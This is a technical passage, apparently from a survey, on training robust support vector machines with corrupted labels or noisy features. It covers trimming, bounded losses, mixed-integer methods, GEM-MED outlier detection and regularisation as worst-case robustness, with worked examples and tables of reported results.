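Each round replaces the second function with its tangent at the example's current score, then solves the resulting convex problem, which takes about as much computation as fitting an SVM. For an example with v below −1, the tangent cancels the slope of the hinge loss, so the example does not affect the fit while it still violates the margin. The objective never rises, and Kanamori and colleagues note that the procedure stops after finitely many rounds. The result is a stationary point, which can be a poor local minimum such as w = −0.04.

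Iterative reweighting suits smooth bounded losses such as 1 − exp(−h). Each round fits an SVM that weights every example by exp(−h), where h is the example's hinge loss from the previous round. An example with h = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.61, and one with h = 8.5 gets 0.0002. The result also depends on the starting point. In the one-outlier example, starting from w = −0.04 gives the outlier a weight of 1 and the clean examples a weight of 0.35.

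*Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* introduces a newer solver. Its loss rises in a straight line, bends smoothly and levels off at 1 where y·f(x) = 0. The solver splits training into simpler subproblems and updates only a small working set of examples in each round, so the computation per round depends on the size of that set rather than the whole training set. The paper proves "global convergence", meaning that the solver reaches a stationary point from any start, though not necessarily the global minimum.

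Mixed-integer programming can find the global minimum and prove that it has done so. Brooks introduced this approach for the ramp loss in 2011. Each example gets a variable z that is either 0 or 1, and its margin constraint becomes

y·f(x) ≥ 1 − ξ − M·z,

where ξ is an ordinary violation of at most 2 and M is now a large constant. Setting z = 1 releases the example from the constraint at a cost of 2C, which is the decision to drop it.

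M is hard to choose. In the one-outlier example, the bad example's hinge loss at w = 1 is 26, so M has to be at least 26. With M = 10, the constraint still binds and the best solution is w = 0.36. But a large M slows the search, which relies on lower bounds from a version of the problem in which z can be a fraction. Cepeda, Gómez and Han (2024) point out in *Robust support vector machines via conic optimization* that when M is large, w = 0 and z = 1/M satisfy every constraint with an objective close to zero, so the lower bound is also close to zero whatever the data.

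Cepeda and colleagues report that Brooks solved 39% of 1,425 test problems. On the rest, the gap between the best solution and the lower bound averaged over 70% after ten minutes. Using a modern commercial solver and a loss that simply counts margin violations, they could not solve problems with 100 examples and three features in ten minutes, and they solved none with 200 examples. *Tightening big Ms in Integer Programming Formulations for Support Vector Machines* (Baldomero-Naranjo, Martínez-Merino and Rodríguez-Chía, 2024) reduces the difficulty by first solving a series of easier problems, without the 0-or-1 restriction, to compute a separate, smaller M for each example.

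| Method | What it finds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Concave-convex procedure | A stationary point | 2,000 examples in Kanamori and colleagues' tests; each round costs about one SVM fit |
| Iterative reweighting | A stationary point | Whatever a weighted SVM can handle |
| Semidefinite relaxation | The optimum of a looser problem | A few hundred examples |
| Mixed-integer programming | The global minimum, with proof | About 100 examples |

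Cepeda and colleagues also proposed a compromise. The penalty ‖w‖² curves upwards, so the loss can curve downwards to a limited extent while the sum of the two remains convex. They derived a loss that uses this allowance and let the solver tune its shape to the data. In their experiments, this loss was competitive with the hinge loss on clean data and better when there were outliers.

### Trimming step by step

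Trimming works with any loss. It chooses a classifier and a fixed share α of the examples together, so that the total loss on the chosen examples is as small as possible. Finding the exact optimum is hard even for linear regression. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, use a simple approximation:

1. Fit the model to all the examples.
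2. Compute every example's loss under the current model.
3. Keep the share α with the smallest losses.
4. Refit the model to those examples and return to step 2.

In the one-outlier example with R = 15 and no offset, the first fit gives w = 0.5. The clean examples then have a loss of 0.5 and the bad one has a loss of 8.5, so trimming one example removes the bad one, and the refit gives w = 1. With R = 25, the first fit gives w = −0.04 and the bad example has zero loss. Trimming then removes a clean example, and the refit does not change w.

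Shen and Sanghavi proved that the method converges for linear regression when only the outputs can be wrong and the features are well spread. If α is below the true clean share and that share is large enough, each round at least halves the distance to the correct coefficients, until it reaches a limit set by measurement noise. More data does not lower this limit, because some bad outputs lie close enough to the fitted line to be kept in every round. If the bad outputs follow a rule of their own, the proof also requires a starting point sufficiently closer to the right rule than to the wrong one.

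The theory does not cover neural networks, but early in training they are more accurate on clean examples than on bad ones. Shen and Sanghavi therefore stopped the first few rounds early, before the network could memorise the errors. They also restarted each round from random weights so that training was less likely to get stuck.

### When a trimmed SVM breaks down

Kanamori and colleagues worked out exactly how much corruption a trimmed SVM can withstand. Their classifier ranks the n training examples from worst to best by y·f(x). It skips the worst μn and minimises

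½‖f‖² − (1/n) · (sum of y·f(x) over the next (ν − μ)n examples).

Here ν replaces C as the regularisation setting, and at least a share ν − μ of the examples become support vectors. With μ = 0 this is an ordinary SVM in a different parametrisation. Let r be the smaller class's share of the clean data, and suppose an adversary can replace any μn examples. If μ < r/2, the size of f stays bounded under every such attack exactly when

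ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ).

If μ is r/2 or more, no value of ν helps. When both conditions hold, the breakdown point of f is μ, and on some datasets one more bad example breaks it.

The condition follows from counting the examples in each class. Suppose there are 200 examples, 50 of them positive, so r = 0.25, and let μ = 0.1. The adversary relabels 20 positive examples as negative, which leaves 30. If the offset then moves far towards the negative side, the remaining positive examples become the worst classified, and trimming drops 20 of them, leaving 10. If the sum covers more than 20 examples, negative ones outnumber positive ones in it, and moving the offset further lowers the objective without limit. The classifier is therefore safe only if ν − μ is at most 20/200 = 0.1, which matches the formula. With balanced classes and the same μ, the limit is 0.6. If the smaller class made up 20% of the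 data, μ = 0.1 would equal r/2, and no setting would be safe.

With a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian, the offset also stays bounded if ν − μ is strictly below the limit. With a linear kernel, the guarantee for the offset also requires ν − μ > 2μ. In the balanced case, ν − μ must therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.6. No value satisfies both conditions in the case with 50 positive examples.

A bounded classifier can still be inaccurate, and the theorem describes the global minimum, which the concave-convex procedure may not find. The theorem's condition still mattered in an experiment by Kanamori and colleagues, who replaced some examples in a 200-point dataset of two interlocking spirals and trained with a Gaussian kernel. When the settings violated the condition, the worst test error in 30 trials was close to 50%.

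### Comparative experiments

Most papers from 2026 modify the shape of the bounded loss. *Sparse and robust geometric twin support vector machine via asymmetric RoBoSS loss* (2026) notes that the ramp loss's ceiling limits the effect of wrong labels but doesn't protect against small random shifts in the examples near the boundary. The pinball loss, which also penalizes examples beyond the margin, handles such shifts better but is sensitive to wrong labels. The paper proposes a smooth, bounded loss to address both problems. However, according to *Sparse ε insensitive zone bounded asymmetric elastic net support vector machines* (2026), two recent bounded losses that combine both protections turn nearly every training example into a support vector. The hybrid truncated loss avoids this by not penalizing examples beyond the margin, and its paper reports higher accuracy with fewer support vectors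 than five other methods.

*Robust support vector model based on bounded asymmetric elastic net loss* (2026) describes a small test with 150 simulated points and three mislabelled outliers in one class. The bounded loss kept the boundary close to the ideal one, while the hinge loss moved it a long way. But SVMs with the squared and pinball losses, which are also unbounded, were only slightly off. An unbounded loss can therefore also limit the damage when there are few outliers.

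Shen and Sanghavi's tests on CIFAR-10, with a neural network, are much larger. "Systematic" errors give all the mislabelled images of a class the same wrong label. Trimming removed five percentage points more than the true share of errors. The test errors were:

| Clean labels | Type of error | Trained on everything | Trimmed | Trained on clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Random | 13.9% | 9.7% | 8.3% |
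| 70% | Random | 26.4% | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| 50% | Random | 35.3% | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| 90% | Systematic | 13.4% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| 70% | Systematic | 26.5% | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| 60% | Systematic | 38.0% | 19.0% | 9.9% |

Trimming undid most of the damage in every row. It made almost no difference on a small sample of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong at random. Ordinary training already came within about 1.6 points of training on clean examples there, so there was little damage to undo.

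For SVMs, the most informative comparison is still the one by Kanamori and colleagues. They relabelled positive examples as negative, tuned every method by cross-validation on the corrupted data, and averaged the clean error over 30 random splits. With linear kernels the results were:

| Data | Method | No flips | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Ordinary SVM | 8.3% | 10.9% | 16.6% | 25.6% |
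| | Ramp loss (ceiling 1) | 8.8% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| | Trimmed SVM | 8.3% | 9.4% | 12.9% | 20.1% |
| Breast cancer | Ordinary SVM | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.6% | 14.8% |
| | Ramp loss (ceiling 1) | 3.5% | 3.4% | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| | Trimmed SVM | 3.3% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 13.6% |

These are severe tests, because flipping 15% of all labels in the spam data mislabels about 38% of the spam. Trimming prevented roughly a third of the resulting increase in error. The advantage was smaller with Gaussian kernels, and on the breast cancer data with 15% flips the trimmed SVM had a slightly higher error rate than the ordinary one (16.0% against 15.0%).

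Xu and colleagues tested distant outliers in 2006. Each training set had 40 points from two overlapping classes and 10 randomly labelled points from a ring around them. As the ring's radius grew from 15 to 75, the ordinary SVM's error rose considerably, while the ramp loss was less affected. ROD with ρ = 0.8 had the lowest error, but 0.8 is exactly the share of points that did not come from the ring. On real speech data, with 100 training examples for each of ten pairs of sounds, the ramp loss and ROD both made significantly fewer errors than the ordinary SVM on six pairs and about as many on the other four.

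### Objections and replies

**Trimming can remove valid examples from small groups.** In the earlier case, a classifier with f(x) = x gives the rare but valid positive examples near −4 a hinge loss of about 5, so they are among the first trimmed. The adversary in the breakdown theorem exploits the same weakness by making the classifier use its whole trimming allowance on correct examples of the smaller class.

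Dropping a rare group has little effect on clean error, but that group may be the one that matters, as in a screening test. A flexible kernel may fit the group well enough to keep its losses low, but it would also fit a cluster of bad examples. It is safer to have a person inspect the examples selected for trimming before they are discarded. Training for the worst-off group does the opposite of trimming, since it gives high-loss examples more weight.

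**Somebody has to guess the fraction.** Shen and Sanghavi tested the effect of trimming too much on their small MNIST sample:

| Clean labels | Type of error | No trimming | 5 points too much | 10 points too much | 15 points too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Systematic | 7.7% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| 60% | Systematic | 33.3% | 15.0% | 14.1% | 20.2% |
| 30% | Random | 19.1% | 15.5% | 19.6% | 32.0% |

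Moderately overestimating how much to trim does little harm when there are many systematic errors, but it can cancel the benefit of trimming when the data are nearly clean or when few clean examples remain. Trimming too little, which the table does not cover, can be worse. If there are two outliers at 25 and trimming removes only one, the other still flips the classifier.

The usual solution is to choose the trimming fraction by cross-validation, even though the validation labels are corrupted too. This is reasonable for uniform label flips, which the 0-1 loss tolerates. If the errors follow a pattern, cross-validation can favour a classifier that has learned them. Tuning also needs care, because the trimmed SVM's advantage became unreliable when Kanamori and colleagues tuned it on a single validation set.

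Xu and colleagues noticed that ROD's weights give another clue to the number of outliers. Many weights are close to 1 and the rest fall to 0 until the quota of examples to drop reaches about the true number of outliers, after which every weight is below 1. Kanamori and colleagues' explanation is that once all the outliers are gone, the rest of the quota is spread over the next-worst examples, whose losses are nearly equal. The ramp loss doesn't require guessing the fraction of outliers, but its ceiling and C still have to be set, and C doesn't correspond directly to a share of the data.

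**Outliers can mask one another.** With one bad example at R = 12 added to the twenty clean ones, the ordinary SVM gives w = 0.8. The bad example has a loss of 10.6 and each clean one has a loss of 0.2, so the bad one is easy to find. With two bad examples at 12, their combined pull of 2.4 exceeds the clean examples' maximum of 2, and w becomes −0.083. Both bad examples now have zero loss and each clean one has a loss of 1.08, so trimming the two examples with the highest loss removes two clean ones.

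Training from several random starts and keeping the result with the lowest objective can help. In the example with one outlier at 25, the objective is 0.70 at the good minimum and 2.08 at the bad one. With hundreds of features, however, a random start may rarely land near the good minimum. The semidefinite relaxation avoids this problem on small datasets. For outliers as extreme as these, limiting the features first is simpler. Clipping x to a range of −2 to 2, fixed in advance, moves both bad examples from 12 to 2. Their combined pull is then at most 0.4, and even the ordinary SVM keeps w at 1.

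## Training the classifier and the outlier detector together

Trimming selects examples only by their loss, so it fails once bad examples determine the boundary. In the earlier problem with twenty clean examples and one bad example at 25, the ordinary SVM gives the bad example zero loss. But that example has a negative label and lies 26 units from every other negative example, so a distance-based detector would find it easily.

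The simplest way to use an outlier detector is to delete the examples it flags and train an ordinary SVM on the rest. The alternative is to estimate the classifier and how trustworthy each example is at the same time, so that each estimate can correct the other. Xie and colleagues compared the two designs. Their joint method, GEM-MED, combines an outlier detector called geometric entropy minimisation (GEM) with a Bayesian relative of the SVM called maximum entropy discrimination (MED).

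### Screening by distance

GEM looks for a class's minimal-entropy set, the region where the class's examples are most concentrated. At the 95% level, this is the region of lowest entropy that contains at least 95% of the class's probability. For a standard normal distribution, it runs from −1.96 to 1.96. GEM treats examples outside the set as anomalies. If the class's distribution is known and the anomalies are spread evenly over the feature space, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more of them.

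In practice the distribution is unknown, so GEM estimates the set from distances:

1. Split the examples of one class at random into two parts.
2. For each example in one part, add up the distances to its k nearest neighbours in the other part.
3. Keep a set share of the examples, those with the smallest totals, and flag the rest.

Because GEM treats each class separately, it can detect a wrong label deep inside the other class, but it can miss one near the boundary. The toy problem with ten examples from −4.5 to 4.5 shows this with k = 2 and without the split. If the example at 4.5 is mislabelled as negative, its two nearest negative neighbours are at −0.5 and −1.5, an average distance of 5.5. If the example at 0.5 is mislabelled instead, the average distance is only 1.5, the same as for the correctly labelled example at −4.5, so screening cannot distinguish them. The wrong label at 0.5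 is still harmful, because a boundary at 1 now fits every training label but has a clean error of 10%.

A classifier can provide the missing information. If there were also a hundred correct positive examples between 0 and 1, the boundary would stay near 0 and the bad example would have a hinge loss above 1. This stops working where most labels are wrong.

Screening also misses tight clusters of bad examples, since they are one another's nearest neighbours. An adversary can exploit this on purpose.

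### Maximum entropy discrimination

An SVM produces a single weight vector. MED, which Jaakkola, Meila and Jebara (1999) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Discrimination*, produces a probability distribution over weight vectors. It begins with a prior distribution P₀ and finds the distribution P that minimises the relative entropy

KL(P‖P₀) = ∫ P log(P/P₀),

subject to the condition that y·f(x) is on average at least ξ for every training example. The relative entropy measures how far P has moved from the prior. The required margin ξ is itself uncertain. Its prior is highest at 1 and falls off exponentially below 1 at a rate C, so the classifier can violate the margin at a price.

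The connection with the SVM is clearest in the equations that Hou, Sricharan and Hero (2017) give in *Latent Laplacian Maximum Entropy Discrimination for Detection of High-Utility Anomalies*. For a linear classifier with a standard normal prior on w, the most probable weight vector is again w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. The coefficients maximise

Σᵢ [αᵢ + log(1 − αᵢ/C)] − ½‖Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ‖².

The SVM's coefficients maximise the same expression without the logarithm, but with a hard limit of C on each αᵢ. In MED, the logarithm makes this limit soft, because it tends to minus infinity as αᵢ approaches C.

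MED is no more robust than the SVM, because the worst-classified examples still have the most influence. Setting the derivative to zero shows that an example with hinge loss h has coefficient αᵢ = C − 1/h if h exceeds 1/C, and zero otherwise. With C = 10, a loss of 0.5 gives a coefficient of 8 and a loss of 5 gives 9.8.

### How GEM-MED combines them

GEM-MED gives each example a hidden variable qᵢ, equal to 1 if the example is sound and 0 if it is an anomaly. It then finds the joint distribution over classifiers and hidden variables that is closest to the prior and meets three conditions on average:

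- For every example, qᵢ(ξᵢ − yᵢf(xᵢ)) is at most zero, so an example with qᵢ = 0 places no demand on the classifier.
- Within each class, the sum of qᵢdᵢ stays below a limit supplied by GEM, where dᵢ is the example's nearest-neighbour distance.
- Within each class, the sum of the qᵢ reaches a set minimum, which prevents the method from discarding everything.

The relative entropy is convex and the conditions are linear in the unknown distribution, so there is exactly one solution. This avoids the local minima of the ramp loss, but the solution is hard to compute. With 1,200 training examples, there are 2¹²⁰⁰ possible combinations of sound and anomalous examples, too many to sum over.

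Given a classifier f, however, the hidden variables are independent of one another. The probability that example i is sound is

1/(1 + exp(ρ − Fᵢ)), with Fᵢ = λᵢ(yᵢf(xᵢ) − 1) − μdᵢ + κ.

The multipliers λᵢ, μ and κ enforce the three conditions, and ρ is zero if the prior gives even odds that an example is sound. Xie and colleagues print the exponent as a product of ρ and Fᵢ, but their derivation leads to the difference used here. With λᵢ = μ = κ = 1 and ρ = 0, the formula gives:

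| Example | y·f(x) | Distance d | Probability of being sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the margin, in a dense region | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| On the wrong side, in a dense region | −0.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| On the margin, isolated | 1 | 4 | 5% |
| On the wrong side, isolated | −0.5 | 4 | 1% |

Screening would treat the first two examples alike because it uses only the distance. As the third row shows, GEM-MED and screening both wrongly treat a rare but valid example as suspect, even when the classifier labels it correctly.

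Training proceeds as follows:

1. Fit ordinary MED to all the data to get starting values for the λᵢ, and set μ and κ to zero.
2. Draw a random classifier given the current trust weights, then draw the hidden variables given that classifier, and repeat. This is Gibbs sampling, and averaging over the draws approximates the sums that are too large to compute.
3. Use the averages to estimate the gradient, and move every multiplier a small step. For example, μ rises if the trusted examples are too spread out, and κ rises if there are too few of them.
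4. Move any multiplier that has left its permitted range back to the nearest allowed value, and return to step 2.

The final score for a point x is Σᵢ q̂ᵢλᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x), where q̂ᵢ is the average of the sampled values of qᵢ. This multiplies each training example's usual coefficient, λᵢyᵢ, by its trust weight, q̂ᵢ, so an example with a trust weight near zero has almost no effect on the score.

### Anomalies on a ring

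Xie and colleagues first tested GEM-MED on simulated data modelled on the ring experiment in the original ROD paper. The two classes are Gaussian, centred at (3, 3) and (−3, −3), with 100 training examples each. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples are anomalies with random labels, placed on a ring whose radius R is 15, 35, 55 or 75. The 4,000 test examples are all clean. Because the classes overlap, even the ideal boundary misclassifies 24% of clean examples.

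The SVM's error rose considerably as the ring grew or the anomalies became more common. GEM-MED had a lower error than the SVM and ROD, whether the researchers varied the radius at 20% corruption or the corruption rate at R = 55. Its trust weights also ranked the anomalies more accurately than ROD's.

This test suits GEM-MED well because the anomalies are sparse and, at the larger radii, far from all clean data, as a distance-based detector requires. Clipping the features would also limit such outliers, but the comparison did not include it.

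The results for ROD are harder to interpret. ROD performed best with its outlier setting ρ at 0.02, regardless of the corruption rate. Xie and colleagues describe ρ as the proportion of anomalies, but in the original ROD it is the minimum share of examples to keep. The value 0.02 is far from the true share under either definition.

### Footsteps and failing sensors

The second test used recordings from the US Army Research Laboratory. The task was to distinguish people walking alone from people leading animals, using four acoustic sensors that picked up background noise and failed intermittently. Sensor 4 was visibly faulty. The training set had 25 subjects from each class, with 24 overlapping segments of sound per subject. The other 100 subjects provided 2,400 test segments.

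Xie and colleagues summarised each segment in 50 numbers per sensor and trained all the classifiers with a Gaussian kernel. The test recordings were corrupted too, so they used GEM, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, to select a "clean" test set. The table gives accuracies. The ROD figures use ρ = 0.2, the best value they found.

| Sensor | Test set | SVM | ROD | Screening, then SVM | GEM-MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
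| 1 | Clean | 71.2% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| | Full | 65.2% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| 2 | Clean | 60.8% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 82.1% |
| | Full | 54.9% | 68.1% | 68.5% | 76.3% |
| 3 | Clean | 60.5% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 66.8% |
| | Full | 50.7% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 60.1% |
| 4 | Clean | 59.6% | 73.2% | 76.5% | 80.1% |
| | Full | 57.0% | 69.8% | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| All four | Clean | 75.9% | 79.8% | 75.2% | 84.0% |
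| | Full | 70.8% | 74.8% | 75.1% | 76.8% |

GEM-MED has the highest accuracy in every row except sensor 3 on the clean test set, where ROD is slightly ahead. In the full test set, 59% of the segments come from people walking alone, so always predicting "walking alone" would be 59% accurate. On sensor 3, GEM-MED barely exceeds this and the other three methods fall below it.

Xie and colleagues say that screening does poorly on sensors 3 and 4 because it misses corrupted examples near the class boundary. The results support this only for sensor 3, where screening made the SVM worse on the clean test set. On sensor 4, screening raised the SVM's accuracy by 17 points and beat ROD. Screening also removed only 5% of the training data, which may be too little for a faulty sensor, so a comparison with several screening levels would have been fairer.

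Better anomaly detection does not explain the gains in accuracy either. On sensor 3, GEM-MED detected anomalies with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 48.1% for ROD, but was slightly less accurate at classifying clean footsteps. On sensor 2, both methods detected anomalies with about 63% accuracy, but GEM-MED was 5.6 points more accurate on clean footsteps. The anomalies on sensor 2 came in bursts and often lay in dense regions, where GEM's distances are least informative.

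### How reliable are the footstep results?

The advantage of joint training depends heavily on the test set. With all four sensors, GEM-MED is 8.8 points more accurate than screening on the clean test set but only 1.7 points more accurate on the full one. The clean set was selected with GEM, which might favour a classifier that also relies on GEM. However, screening relies on GEM too, and its accuracy with all four sensors is nearly the same on both test sets, while the other methods score 5 to 8 points lower on the full one.

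It is also unclear which test set the higher figures come from. *Learning to classify with possible sensor failures* (Xie, Nasrabadi and Hero, 2014) reported the same figures for ROD and GEM-MED without mentioning a screened test set. A longer paper with the same title (Xie, Nasrabadi and Hero, 2015) added the same figures for the SVM and for screening, and described the test set as all the remaining subjects. Only the 2016 paper calls these the results on clean data and adds lower figures for the full set. The longer paper also mentions reweighting the screening method's errors, which the 2016 paper leaves out, although the figures are the same. The safer estimate of the benefit of joint training over screening is therefore 1.7 points, at least with all four sensors.

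A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The reported standard errors are 2.5 points for GEM-MED and 3.3 for screening, so if the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.1. Even the 4.2-point lead over ROD on the clean test set has a standard error of about 3.4. For single sensors, the SVM's standard errors reach 14 points. The 2,400 test segments also contain less information than 2,400 independent segments would, because they overlap and come from only 100 people.

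Xie and colleagues' claim that GEM-MED, unlike ROD, needs no tuning parameter to control the proportion of anomalies is true only in a narrow sense. The user must still set the minimum total trust in each class, which plays much the same role as ROD's quota, as well as the number of neighbours, the kernel width and the prior. Xie and colleagues chose the three step sizes by cross-validation. The error rose sharply when the steps were too large, but the method tolerated roughly a fourfold range for each, so the choice need not be very precise. The 2014 version chose its cutoff automatically, at the largest jump in the sorted density estimates.

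### Later work

The evidence for GEM-MED comes from the group that designed it. Xie's 2017 thesis, *Robust Learning from Multiple Information Sources*, presents the method again with the same ring experiment and tuning. The thesis also proposes a different method for data from several sensors, which trains a classifier for each sensor and retrains the classifiers according to how much they disagree. It doesn't require identifying individual bad examples.

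The closest successor is LatLapMED, by Hou and colleagues, but it addresses a different problem. It looks for rare examples that matter to an expert, such as malicious network traffic, among other rare examples that do not. The method alternates between GEM, which selects the unusual examples, and a version of MED, which learns from a few labels which of them matter. The classifier's scores then adjust the distances that GEM uses in the next round. The first round is equivalent to screening, so comparing it with later rounds shows what the feedback adds. In a simulation, the later rounds recovered more than half of the important examples that the first round had missed.

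Hou and colleagues also tested LatLapMED on two sets of 40,000 network connections, of which 1,000 were malicious and 600 had labels. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, it found 60% and 82% of the malicious connections, while none of the ten two-stage methods found more than 33% on either set. It took just under a minute, while the others took between 2 and 32 seconds. On data from Reddit it did only slightly better than the best two-stage method, finding 85.4% of the important examples compared with 84.6%.

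These results show that feedback between a detector and a classifier can be very valuable, but they don't transfer directly to corrupted training data, because LatLapMED relies on labels that mark which unusual examples matter, whereas GEM-MED has to estimate which labels are reliable. Both methods also depend on nearest-neighbour distances, which become less informative as the number of features grows. In Hou and colleagues' simulations, LatLapMED's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.76 with three features to 0.48 with six, and the footstep data had 50 features per sensor.

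## Regularisation as protection against small errors in the features

Trimming and outlier detection assume that a few examples are badly wrong and the rest are sound. Measurement error often makes every feature value slightly wrong instead, without making any example stand out. The penalty on ‖w‖ in every SVM protects against such errors, and for linear classifiers an exact formula gives the amount of protection.

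### The worst case for a fixed total shift

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an adversary who may move the training points in any direction, provided that the distances add up to no more than c. The labels stay as they are. For any given w and b, the largest total hinge loss that this adversary can cause is

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)) + c·‖w‖.

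Training against the adversary is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus a norm penalty.

The first half of the proof gives an upper bound that holds for any dataset. Moving a point by a distance d changes its score by at most d·‖w‖, and the hinge loss is never steeper than 1, so the loss on that point rises by at most d·‖w‖. If the distances moved add up to at most c, the total loss rises by at most c·‖w‖.

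The remaining step is to show that the adversary can reach the bound. If the adversary takes an example with y·f(x) ≤ 1, where the hinge loss is already sloping, and moves it the whole distance c straight towards the wrong side, its loss rises by exactly c·‖w‖. The proof uses the theorem's condition that the data are non-separable only here, to guarantee that such an example exists for every w and b. If no hyperplane classifies every example correctly, each classifier gets at least one wrong, and the adversary can move that one.

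We can check the formula on two points, a positive example at 2 and a negative one at 1, with f(x) = wx and no offset. Both points lie on the same side of 0, so no w separates them. At w = 1 their losses are 0 and 2. An adversary with c = 0.5 can move the negative example from 1 to 1.5, which raises the total loss from 2 to 2.5 and matches the formula. Moving the positive example to 1.5 instead would leave its loss at 0, because y·f(x) would still be above 1.

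If the negative example is at −1 instead, the data are separable. At w = 2, the values of y·f(x) are 4 and 2. Pushing the negative example to −0.5 lowers its value from 2 to 1, which leaves the total loss at zero, although the formula gives a loss of 1. The penalised loss is now only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the two training problems have different solutions. The penalised loss is lowest at w = 1, while the worst-case loss is zero for every w from 2 upwards.

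### What the penalty insures against

If the feature vectors recorded in corrupted training data lie within a total distance c of the correct ones, the classifier's total hinge loss on the correct vectors is at most its total loss on the recorded ones plus c·‖w‖. Each misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so this bound also limits how many training examples the classifier would get wrong with the correct features.

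The usual SVM penalises ½‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, but the two penalties produce the same classifiers after retuning. If w is the SVM's solution for a given C, and is not zero, it also minimises the total hinge loss plus c·‖w‖ with

c = ‖w‖/C,

because both objectives then balance at the same point. In the earlier problem with ten positive examples at 1 and ten negative ones at −1, C = 0.1 gave w = 1. This corresponds to c = 10, or half a unit per example if the errors are spread evenly.

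This protection assumes that the labels are correct, and it treats every direction alike. An error of one unit counts the same whether the feature is in metres or millimetres. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor note that the common step of rescaling features to similar variances amounts to assuming larger errors in the features that vary more. The penalty also depends on how the shift is measured. For example, if the size of a shift is the largest change in any single feature, the penalty becomes c times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

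The formula also suggests a way to choose the penalty without cross-validation, by setting c to the expected total error. For 1,000 examples that are off by 0.02 on average, c would be 20. This choice is cautious because the formula assumes an adversary whose errors all point in the harmful direction, while random errors point in all directions.

The same result helps explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data. As the training set grows, almost every test example has a training example of the same class nearby, so the test set resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training set. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor used this idea in a new proof that SVMs with suitable kernels approach the lowest possible error as data accumulate.

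### Separate limits for each example

Suppose instead that every example may move by up to ε, whatever happens to the others. The worst-case loss on one example is then

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε‖w‖).

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) note in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* that minimising this objective is nearly the same as training a soft-margin SVM. The difference is that the penalty is inside the hinge, so examples far beyond the margin add nothing to the loss.

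Limiting the error in each example separately can be too pessimistic. If the errors across all n examples can add up to c, the whole error could fall on any one example, so each separate limit must be c. The penalty can then reach nc·‖w‖. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor use this to explain earlier findings that an ordinary regularised SVM often beats one with separate limits when the errors are non-adversarial noise.

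Separate limits make more sense when the measurement errors are known, perhaps from calibrating an instrument. Let Vᵢ be the covariance matrix of the errors in example i. The standard deviation that these errors give to the score is √(wᵀVᵢw), and the margin constraint becomes

yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + t·√(wᵀVᵢw),

where ξᵢ is the permitted violation. To meet the original constraint with 90% probability, t must be 1.28 if the errors are normally distributed, or 3 if nothing is known beyond a mean of zero and the covariance. Constraints of this form give a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle well. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one feature and 1 in another, and are independent, a unit of weight on the second feature costs ten times as much as one on the first.

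Shivaswamy and colleagues developed this approach in 2006 for noisy and incomplete features. They assumed that only the mean and covariance of each example were known, and proved that their SVM was equivalent to one with an uncertainty set around every example (as recounted in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017).

### Wasserstein DRO

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a set distance of the training data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one into the other. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved that if the radius is ρ and labels cannot change, the worst-case average hinge loss of a linear classifier is

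average hinge loss + ρ‖w‖.

This formula is the previous one divided by n, with ρ = c/n, but it also holds for separable data. The adversary can now split an example and move a small part of its probability a long way. In the separable two-point case, with w = 2 and ρ = 0.25, moving 1% of the negative example's probability by a distance of 50 raises the average loss from 0 to 0.495. Moving a smaller part further brings the loss arbitrarily close to ρ‖w‖ = 0.5. This requires unbounded features. If the features are bounded, as pixel brightnesses between 0 and 255 are, the penalty is again only an upper bound.

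Other losses give related penalties. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) shows that for the squared hinge loss, when movement is measured by squared distance, the worst-case loss is (root-mean-square hinge loss + ρ‖w‖)².

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also let the adversary flip labels, with a finite penalty for each flip. An example with y·f(x) = 5 has zero loss but would have a loss of 6 after a flip, so training discourages very confident scores. They consider allowing flips more realistic than ordinary regularisation, which assumes every label is correct.

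With kernels, the shifts take place in the larger feature space. A Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct points, so the total-shift formula becomes an upper bound. Moving an input by a distance d moves its feature vector by

√(2 − 2·exp(−σd²)).

With σ = 1, this is 0.14 for d = 0.1, and it never exceeds 1.41 however large d is. Even a gross error in one example's features therefore uses little of the budget, which is consistent with the limited influence of outliers under a Gaussian kernel.

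| Permitted errors | Worst-case hinge loss | When the formula is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift of c | Total hinge loss + c‖w‖ | Linear classifier, non-separable data |
| Shift of ε for each example | Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖) | Any linear classifier with unbounded features |
| Wasserstein radius ρ, labels fixed | Average hinge loss + ρ‖w‖ | Linear classifier, unbounded features |
| Total shift of c in a Gaussian kernel's feature space | At most total hinge loss + c‖f‖ | Not exact in general |

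### The single-perturbation and extreme-empirical-loss SVMs

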